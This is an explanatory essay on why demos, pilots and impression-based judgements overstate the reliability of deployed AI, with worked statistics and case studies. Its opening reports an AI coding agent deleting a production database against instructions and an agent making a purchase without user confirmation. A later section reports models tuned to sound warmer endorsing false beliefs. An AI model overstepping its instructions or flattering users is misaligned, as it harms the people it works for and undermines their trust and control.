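# Why impression-based demos and pilots overpredict the reliability of deployed AI

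## What demos and pilots measure, and what reliability in use means

AI systems that impress people in a demonstration or small trial often fail more in ordinary use. Internal assessments rated Replit's coding assistant as capable, but in deployment in 2025 it deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on) against its instructions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists that case beside two others: a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent here means an AI system that takes actions itself instead of only producing text. Such cases show that these failures happen, but we can't tell how often without also knowing how many times the same products worked, which companies rarely publish.

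A demo presents a system on cases the presenters chose. A pilot is a limited trial in a real or near-real setting, usually small, short and closely supported. Deployment is routine use by ordinary users on whatever cases arise. People who watch a demo, and many who run a pilot, form an impression-based judgement, which is one overall verdict reached without a fixed list of cases or a scoring rule. This verdict mostly reflects capability, or what the system can do at least some of the time. The person deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know its reliability, which is how dependably it does its intended job under stated conditions over a stated period.

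That definition comes from engineering. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. "It summarises referral letters well" has none of these. "On scanned letters from these four clinics, from January to June, staff had to correct fewer than two summaries in a hundred" has the first two, so someone can collect the evidence to test it. Evidence can also become outdated. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in June, a pilot from March is weak support for the product on sale in September, and Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts.

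### How a capable system can be unreliable

Suppose two hypothetical agents each try the same ten tasks many times. Agent A always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two, while Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Both average 80%, so they get the same score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that reports only the average. In use, A's owner can learn which two tasks not to give it, but B's owner can't be sure that any given attempt will succeed. Yet B is easier to demo, because a presenter who can make a few attempts beforehand will almost always have a success to show on any of the ten tasks.

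Rabanser and colleagues quantify this difference. For each task, they take the success rate *p* over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, because a task that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds. Agent B scores 0.36.

Besides consistency, the study measures robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out, a date format changes or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety here means only how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much damage follows. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but reliability rose only slightly. The study used only two benchmarks, but the result is evidence against the assumption that reliability improves as much as capability.

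A system can also fail when none of its parts has failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair. Testing the model alone would miss this problem because it comes from how the document store, the model and the technician work together.

### Four measures of accuracy

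Many of the best-documented deployments involve systems that flag people, such as patients who may be getting sicker or may have an eye disease. Studies of these systems repeatedly use four measures. The table below shows 100 invented patients, ten of whom have the illness that the system looks for.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
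| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 78 of 90, or about 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases, here 8 of 20, or 40%, so a nurse who answers the alarms finds nothing wrong three times out of five. Accuracy is not much help here, because the system classifies 86 of the 100 patients correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would classify 90 correctly.

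PPV depends heavily on case mix, the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases. If the same system moves to a hospital where one patient in a hundred is ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then among 1,000 patients it flags 8 of the 10 who are ill and 132 of the 990 who are not. Its PPV drops from 40% to about 6%. A pilot on a ward full of very sick people can therefore overstate the PPV to expect where illness is rarer, even if the software has no fault.

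The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is calculated from a system's scores before anyone sets the score that triggers an alarm. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. For example, 10 ill and 90 healthy patients make 900 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient scores higher in 765 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rabanser and colleagues use the same calculation to test whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. AUROC is useful for comparing systems because it does not depend on the alarm threshold, but for the same reason it does not show how many false alarms a hospital will get at the threshold it picks.

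### The gap and where it comes from

The subject of all the checks is one quantity: the success rate that the pilot suggests, minus the success rate in use. If a system handles 18 of 20 pilot cases correctly and later 72% of the cases in routine work, the gap is 18 percentage points. The word "suggests" is there because a demo usually produces no rate at all, only a number in the heads of the audience. The subtraction also makes sense only if both rates count the same thing as success. The gap can be negative, when a system does better in use than its trial promised. It has several possible sources:

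- Too few cases. A handful of successes can be luck, and buyers tend to go ahead with the systems that had the luck.
- Selected cases. Presenters, or keen members of staff, pick examples that they already know will work.
- Lenient or global judging. A fluent answer gets credit for being correct, and a single overall verdict hides the errors underneath.
- A wrong definition of success. The pilot scores something close to the real job but not the same, a central issue with the sepsis model that the hospital software company Epic sells.
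- Cleaner inputs, such as sharp photographs and complete records.
- More cooperative users. Pilot staff know what to type, whereas in an Oxford trial medical chatbots did far better alone than with members of the public using them.
- Narrower tasks. The pilot covers three common kinds of request, and deployment brings the rest.
- Extra support. The vendor's engineers fix faults the same day, then go home when the pilot ends.

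These eight sources overlap, so their effects should not be expected to add up as separate amounts. For example, a clinic that sends only its best photographs to a pilot has both selected its cases and cleaned its inputs. But each source needs a different remedy, and the checks that follow are organised around the list.

### The "evaluation gap" in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report is about general-purpose AI and mostly discusses benchmarks, but its reasons for the gap also apply fairly well to a pilot at a single hospital or company.

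Many benchmarks do not measure the abilities they are named for. Models can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and some have probably seen the test questions during training. Even a valid score is limited evidence of how a model will behave with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. One software agent wrote code that ran and would have passed an automatic test, but people had to do extensive work on its documentation, formatting and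 quality before a real project could use it.

Bengio and colleagues put no overall figure on the gap, which would be hard to calculate because the tests count so many different things. They judge that tests often overstate practical usefulness, but they also report experiments in which models scored below their real ability, so a poor result doesn't prove that a model is incapable. Their evidence stops at December 2025 and models have improved since, so the examples of what AI gets wrong will become outdated sooner than the argument about tests.

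### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

A much cruder figure has reached a wider audience. On 18 August, Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue growth, and that the vast majority stall with little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Other outlets turned this into "95% of generative AI pilots fail", citing MIT.

The source is a set of preliminary findings by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*. They worked with Project NANDA, an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations (Estrada's article gave the number of interviews as 150), collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The famous figure goes back to a chart with these numbers:

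| Share of all organisations that had | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

Every percentage in the chart is a share of all organisations, including those that never tried the tools. Rob Wiblin, of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, pointed out in April 2026 that a quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded. The equivalent share for general-purpose chatbots is four in five. Challapally and colleagues make the same mistake as journalists, treating three different claims as if they were one: that 95% of organisations get zero return, that 5% of integrated pilots extract millions in value, and that enterprise AI has a 95% failure rate.

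The figure of a quarter is also uncertain, because it probably comes from a small sample. The chart appears to rest on the 52 interviews. If so, 20% is about ten organisations and 5% is two or three, and one more success would have raised the rate by roughly ten points.

The report defines success in two ways. Beside the chart, a successful tool is one that users or executives credited with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. The authors looked at returns six months after the pilot, which they concede may be too short for complex systems. Wiblin notes that a project that breaks even, or will pay off next year, fails by this standard. He also notes that the authors recommend the kind of agent framework they develop. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is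 a reason to want the raw data. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) recounts that ten weeks later a Wharton business school report, using a different measure, found that 75% of enterprises were already seeing a positive return.

Even if the 95% figure were correct, it would measure financial return, not reliability. A hypothetical clinic could buy a dictation tool that makes almost no errors and save no money, because its doctors go home earlier on the same salaries. A hypothetical sales team could profit from a tool that gets every fifth email wrong, as long as having someone delete the bad ones costs little. Sometimes a tool may be profitable but nobody can show it. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company asked Challapally and colleagues how to justify a tool that speeds up a team's work without changing revenue or any cost the company measures.

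Pilots also stall for reasons that have little to do with wrong answers. A follow-up article in Fortune (2025) emphasized the expertise and experimentation needed to fit a language model into a company's existing processes. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a Google Cloud survey that identified unpredictable costs and technical complexity as causes. Nearly 60% of executives described trouble with integration and deployment.

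In the NANDA study, Challapally and colleagues asked executives and users what most often kept pilots from growing. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about the quality of the model's output came second, so some of the stalled tools were probably unreliable. But these are ratings of how often people met an obstacle. Nobody counted how often a tool got a case right, in the pilot or afterwards, so the 95% figure gives neither of the two rates that make up the gap.

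## How much a short run of successes can show

Suppose a tool for reading referral letters handles all 20 letters in a demo correctly. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run.

### Failure rates that a clean run rules out

Call the failure rate *p*. The tool succeeds on any one letter with probability 1 − *p*, and on *n* letters in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it failed half the time, 20 straight successes would be a one-in-a-million event, so nobody should believe that rate. If it failed 10% of the time, it would get through 20 letters about 12% of the time, which isn't unusual enough to dismiss. Statisticians conventionally dismiss a rate if it would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is the one that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

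*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 letters, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so *p* is 13.9%. A tool that fails on about one letter in seven could still get all 20 right.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the borderline rate is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a death or complication. A surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

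| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that a system failing 2% of the time gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | practically zero |

Making the bound ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same figures, 299 and 2,995.

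The last column helps explain why flawless demos are so common. A system that fails 2% of the time gets through 20 cases without a failure with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about two in three such demos are flawless. Over 10,000 uses, the same system will fail about 200 times. A demo can be flawless even if the vendor hid nothing, because 20 cases are often too few to reveal a 2% failure rate.

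A test with one failure can still be useful, but it needs more trials to show the same reliability. One failure in 20 cases raises the highest plausible failure rate from 14% to about 22%. A tester who allows for one failure needs 473 trials, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%.

Some AI researchers already report clean runs this way. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns plain-language requirements into a formal engineering language and keeps revising its output until a checker finds no errors. It succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper claims only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for prompts and models like those tested.

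The 14% figure is an upper bound. The letter-reading tool might fail far less often, so a buyer who plans for 14% may turn down a good product. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to using 95% bounds in later decisions, and recommends combining the new data with what people already know. For example, suppose similar tools have failed on 10 of 100 letters, and the buyer thinks that record is fully relevant to this tool. Adding the 20 letters this tool read correctly gives 10 failures in 120, or about 8%. That figure is more useful for planning than 0% or 14%, although it depends on how similar the other tools are.

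### How a demo breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases the system will handle in use, but a demo usually breaks both assumptions.

If the presenter picks the cases, a longer run of successes may add almost no evidence of reliability. Suppose a tenth of a clinic's letters are handwritten and the tool fails on all of them. A presenter who brings only typed letters could show 20 successes or 2,000, and the tool would still fail on a tenth of the clinic's letters. Pilots have a milder version of this problem. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, note that early testers may give a product different tasks from the ones later users will. Testers who know how the two mixes differ can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of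 task they sampled too rarely, but they can't correct for kinds that never came up.

Test cases that resemble each other are not independent trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against treating invoices that share one supplier's template as separate trials. If a system reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, 20 successes on invoices from four suppliers count as only four successful trials, which leave a failure rate of up to 53% plausible.

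The formula also requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. A developer who checks the results as they come in, and stops as soon as they look good, needs a bound that holds at every check, such as the one Li and colleagues construct. Ignoring this requirement can cause a large error. A system that fails on 10% of cases has only a 12% chance of completing a clean run of 20, but a presenter who tries five runs of 20 has a 48% chance of getting at least one clean run to show.

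Even an honest count of failures doesn't show how many kinds of failure the test missed, yet developers often fix each problem as it appears and then treat the system as ready. Li and colleagues studied about 5,000 real sessions of people using AI coding agents and, with a language model's help, sorted the failures into 538 categories. In simulations that drew randomly from these sessions, their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of producing a new kind of failure. Broader categories would have lowered that number, so it isn't a target for other products. But with so much variety, a team that fixes everything it sees in a 20-session pilot should expect new kinds of failure afterwards.

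### Choosing the best of several products

Buyers often watch several products and pick the one that did best. This adds an upward bias to their estimate of its reliability, even when every vendor is honest and every case is typical.

Suppose ten products each succeed on 80% of cases, and a buyer tries each of them on 20 cases. Their scores will differ by luck alone. The best score will average about 93%, and there is roughly a one-in-nine chance that at least one product gets a perfect 20. A buyer who picks the top scorer and expects it to keep performing at that level will overestimate its success rate by about 13 percentage points on average. With 200 cases per product, the best score would average about 84%, reducing the overestimate to about 4 points.

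A score depends partly on quality and partly on luck. The winner of a contest has usually had better-than-average luck, which doesn't carry over to the next set of cases, so its score tends to drop. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where organisations rank their options by uncertain estimates of value.

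Choosing the winner is still sensible when products differ, because the winner is likely to be better than average even if it is not as good as its score. Suppose true success rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the buyer tests each product on 100 cases, which makes the standard deviation due to luck about 4 points as well. The share of the winner's lead over the mean that reflects real quality is, on average, *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the spread in quality and *e* is the spread due to luck. Here that share is one half, so the best of ten products will score about 89% on average but have a true rate of about 84%.

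Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. The researchers also scored the versions on 600 separate items not used for selection. With 16 test items, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test items than on the separate ones. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of the models were small, but better models wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from choosing by a noisy score.

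The remedy is to retest the winner on cases that nobody used to choose it. The winner is as likely to be unlucky as lucky on the new cases, so its new score is right on average. That score should replace the old one, because averaging the two would bring back some of the bias. If the buyer retests three finalists and again picks the highest scorer, a smaller bias returns. The new test also needs enough cases to make a single score precise. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

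This effect was the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by having visitors vote between two answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released its Llama 4 models, and the site let companies publish only their preferred result. As a check, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

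LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but a company that can publish its best result benefits from this kind of random difference. The more important disagreement is about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from private testing, though its text is inconsistent about how many variants that takes. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. It also promised the same remedy, a retest on new cases. When a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

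### Staged demonstrations

A promotional video is the extreme case of selection, because the presenter chooses the task, the conditions and the take.

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and respond to speech in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google later confirmed its team had typed the prompts and shown the model still images. In one scene the model appears to follow a ball hidden under moving cups. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post Google published alongside the video, explains that the team had first given the model two worked examples of cups changing places, and that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right". In another scene the model seems to invent a geography game, but the team had described the game to it beforehand.

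Google said in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" on the grounds that the prompts and answers were genuine (Fortune, 2023). They may well have been, but someone who saw only the video couldn't know about the still images or the worked examples, and even the blog post doesn't give the number of failed attempts. Google agreed to unlist the video after an inquiry by a US advertising watchdog, which did not rule on whether the video was misleading (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024).

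Viewers of Tesla's 2016 self-driving video had less information. The video shows a Model X driving through California, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made it when he testified in a lawsuit in 2022. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, drivers had to take control during test runs, and one test car hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the aim was to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Fortune (2023), covering the same testimony, noted that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, never mentioned the failed runs in the video or in public. In 2021, The New York Times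 had reported the mapping and a crash, citing anonymous sources.

Taken at face value, a film of one successful drive is a sample of one, which rules out only failure rates above 95%. If the company filmed attempts until one succeeded and published only that one, the film doesn't rule out even those rates, because a car that completed the route one time in 50 could have produced the same footage.

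### Shrinking effects outside AI

Small samples and selection also inflate results in public policy. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared small and large trials of nudges, which are minor changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that encourage people to do something like get a vaccine. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two US teams that apply nudges in government, the average was 1.4 points.

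The teams gave the researchers all their results, whether or not the nudge had worked, whereas journals receive and print only a selection. The researchers estimated that a study with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a journal. The journal trials were also much smaller. In the working-paper version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the typical journal trial gave the nudge to 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. In a trial that small, an estimate had to reach roughly 4.4 points to count as statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach that threshold only by luck, and would then appear at least three times as effective as it was.

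In the published version, the researchers attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves. The journal trials used more face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Because the nudges differed, the comparison doesn't show the same nudge shrinking from 8.7 points to 1.4, but it does show how misleading a collection of published successes can be. When the researchers asked people to predict the government result, the median guess was 4 points. People who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4.

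*The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) groups the reasons programmes do worse when they expand under statistical inference, the population and the situation. In *Will It Scale?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List give five causes of this "voltage drop", beginning with false positives, or flukes in the original trial. They describe a smart thermostat whose energy savings disappeared once it reached ordinary homes, because customers overrode its settings. Retesting would have exposed a fluke, but a larger trial with the same helpful participants would not have revealed this problem.

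A buyer can't use these figures to predict how far a particular AI product will fall short, for example by dividing an impressive pilot result by six because the effects of nudges shrank by that much. But the same mechanism applies to AI pilots, since it requires only small trials and a tendency to publicise the ones with good results.

### What a demo can prove

A single success in a demo proves that the system can do the task under the conditions actually used, which may differ from those that viewers assume. Gemini's answers, for example, showed that it could work out a cup swap from still images and worked examples, which is a narrower ability than following live video.

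Failures can be more informative than successes. Suppose a vendor claims one error in 10,000 cases and the system makes an error in a demo of 20. If the claim were true, the chance of any error in the demo would be about 0.2%. The vendor presumably chose cases it expected to go well, which makes the failure stronger evidence against the claim. The buyer should still find out what went wrong, because a lost internet connection at the venue may have little to do with the software. But if an agent sends one patient's records to another patient, and nothing in its design would have prevented this, the buyer can reject the agent without estimating its error rate.

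A clean demo is also stronger evidence if the buyer supplies the cases. Twenty letters drawn at random from last month's post come much closer to meeting the formula's assumptions, so the 14% bound roughly applies. Twenty letters that staff found unusually difficult would be better still, because a tool that reads all of them correctly is probably more reliable on ordinary ones. Either way, the buyer should see every result from the first attempt onwards.

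## Replacing overall impressions with recorded judgements

A buyer who draws 20 letters at random and sees all 20 results can still misjudge them. People who read pages of AI output tend to form an impression of its quality instead of counting its errors, and good prose improves that impression. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes language models' output as fluent, plausible in context and often indistinguishable from an expert's. When people write, sloppy sentences are often a sign of sloppy facts, but a language model's sentences are equally smooth whether the facts in them are real or invented.

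### How people generalise from a few answers

People also extend their impressions to cases that nobody has seen. A manager who watches a system summarise three kinds of contract well has to guess whether it can handle a fourth, and that guess determines what staff will use it for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern behind such guesses the "human generalization function". They write *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) for the probability that a person who has seen model *f*'s answer to question *x*′ gives to *f* answering another question *x* correctly.

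The researchers measured this function with an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these inferences, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would cause one, with an AUROC of 0.81.

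According to that predictor, people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer, but only 32% of the time after a right one. If so, a demo without errors leaves out the observations most likely to change viewers' minds.

A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still do worse in use if people trust it on the wrong ones. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. Model B answers all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users soon see that A can only do arithmetic, so they give it nothing else. After watching B solve a multivariable problem, they assume it can do the easier kind too, and give it all three types. With 100 questions of each type, A would answer 100 out of 100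 correctly and B would answer 200 out of 300, or 67%.

B still supplies twice as many right answers as A, so the better choice depends on how harmful wrong answers are. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, A's net benefit is 100 and B's is 200 − 100α, so A is better whenever α is above 1. It makes sense to rely on a model only where its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

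Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models at several of these thresholds, using their predictor in place of people. At the 50% threshold, people's expectations fitted GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, better than any other model, but at 99% GPT-4 had the worst score. In one of the survey's examples of a failed expectation, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong.

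The ranking at high stakes is weak evidence. At the 99% threshold, the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The researchers calculated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and each simulated person had seen only one answer. All eight models are also long out of date. But the example of A and B doesn't depend on that ranking and still gives a buyer a reason to test each kind of task separately, even when results on one seem to predict results on another.

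### Expected, felt and measured speed

People can misjudge a tool even after many hours of using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They completed 246 of these tasks, at about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

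The table shows what people expected, what the programmers felt had happened, and the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 76 minutes |
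| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly, because a person who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

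Screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

The "measured" times also came from the programmers, who logged how long they spent on each task. Their overall impression was that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but their task-by-task records, compared across the two randomly assigned groups, showed that the work took about a fifth longer with AI.

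The slowdown, for which METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, may no longer hold. In a second experiment, which started in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up such programmers by early 2026, but the experiment can't establish by how much.

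Self-reports from 2026 are far more favourable. In a May survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Some of them may be right, but no one timed their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

### Ease of use and accuracy in hospitals

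An August 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, includes both users' opinions and an item-by-item check of an assistant that summarises patients' notes in Epic's record software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), 97.8% of the clinicians who answered a survey found the assistant easy to use. The researchers also built an automated checker, which split 671 summaries into 40,452 separate facts and flagged 11.79% of them as invented, or about seven per summary. On average, the assistant drew on only 5.8% of a patient's available notes.

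Physicians verified the checker on five summaries containing 295 facts, and disagreed with it on nine. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout, and always in the same direction, the true share of invented facts could be as low as about 9% or as high as about 15%. Five summaries is also a very small sample, because facts from the same summary are not independent trials. The 5.8% figure doesn't show how much important information was missing, because hospital notes often repeat each other. Measuring that would require listing the important facts in each record and counting how many the summary left out.

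Only 45.9% of the clinicians themselves felt comfortable relying on the output with little checking, and only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Ease of use and users' satisfaction with medical chatbots are worth asking about, but a pilot that asked about nothing else would have reported near-unanimous approval.

A tool's effect on its users can also matter in its own right. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care, AI drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the researchers described the objective time savings as modest but linked the drafts to lower burnout among doctors. A hospital could reasonably pay for such a tool to reduce burnout, provided it knows that the tool saves little time. Hughes, covering the same study, adds that the benefit could disappear if any time saved leads to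 higher demands on doctors.

Some pilots track how much users edit the output, on the theory that good drafts need few changes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone that compared AI drafts with ones by physicians. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, yet the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes the concern that people trust polished AI text and overlook its mistakes. A low editing rate can therefore mean either that a draft was good or that nobody checked it closely.

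### Itemised scoring, step by step

Itemised scoring replaces the single verdict with marks against written criteria. The team writes the criteria before anyone sees an output, since people who already like a system may choose criteria that suit it. Each criterion should be a question that two people with the patient's record would answer the same way. "Does the medicine list match the final prescription?" meets that standard better than "Is the summary accurate?" The team also lists fatal errors, which fail an output no matter how good the rest is.

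The team then decides what to count, because the choice can greatly change the result. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) counted sentences. Clinicians checked 12,999 of them, found invented content in 1.47%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counted whole summaries and found invented content in 42% of those written by GPT-4. The systems and tasks differed, but the unit alone could produce a gap this large. If each fact in a 60-fact summary has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 45% of summaries (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) will have at least one error.

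Next, someone who won't be scoring removes any sign of which system produced each output and mixes in some human work. Hiding the source prevents raters from favouring or punishing AI, and the human work provides a baseline for the AI's score. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, a blinded comparison of very short summaries, reviewers preferred the AI's version in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%. The physicians' versions sometimes left out key details, which a review of the AI's summaries alone would not have revealed.

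Two raters then score every output without consulting each other. The share of outputs on which they agree is a poor measure of how well the criteria work, because two people who rarely find errors will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose two raters each report a fatal error in 10 of 100 summaries, but only five of those are the same summaries. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet half of each rater's alarms are ones the other rater didn't raise. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

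κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both raters would report an error by chance in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, and neither would in 0.9 × 0.9, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For comparison, the two reviewers in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* reached 0.84 when they labelled invented content in answers about heart failure. A low kappa usually means that the criteria are vague, so the team should discuss the disagreements, rewrite the criteria and score everything again. A high kappa doesn't prove that the raters are right, because both may overlook the same mistake.

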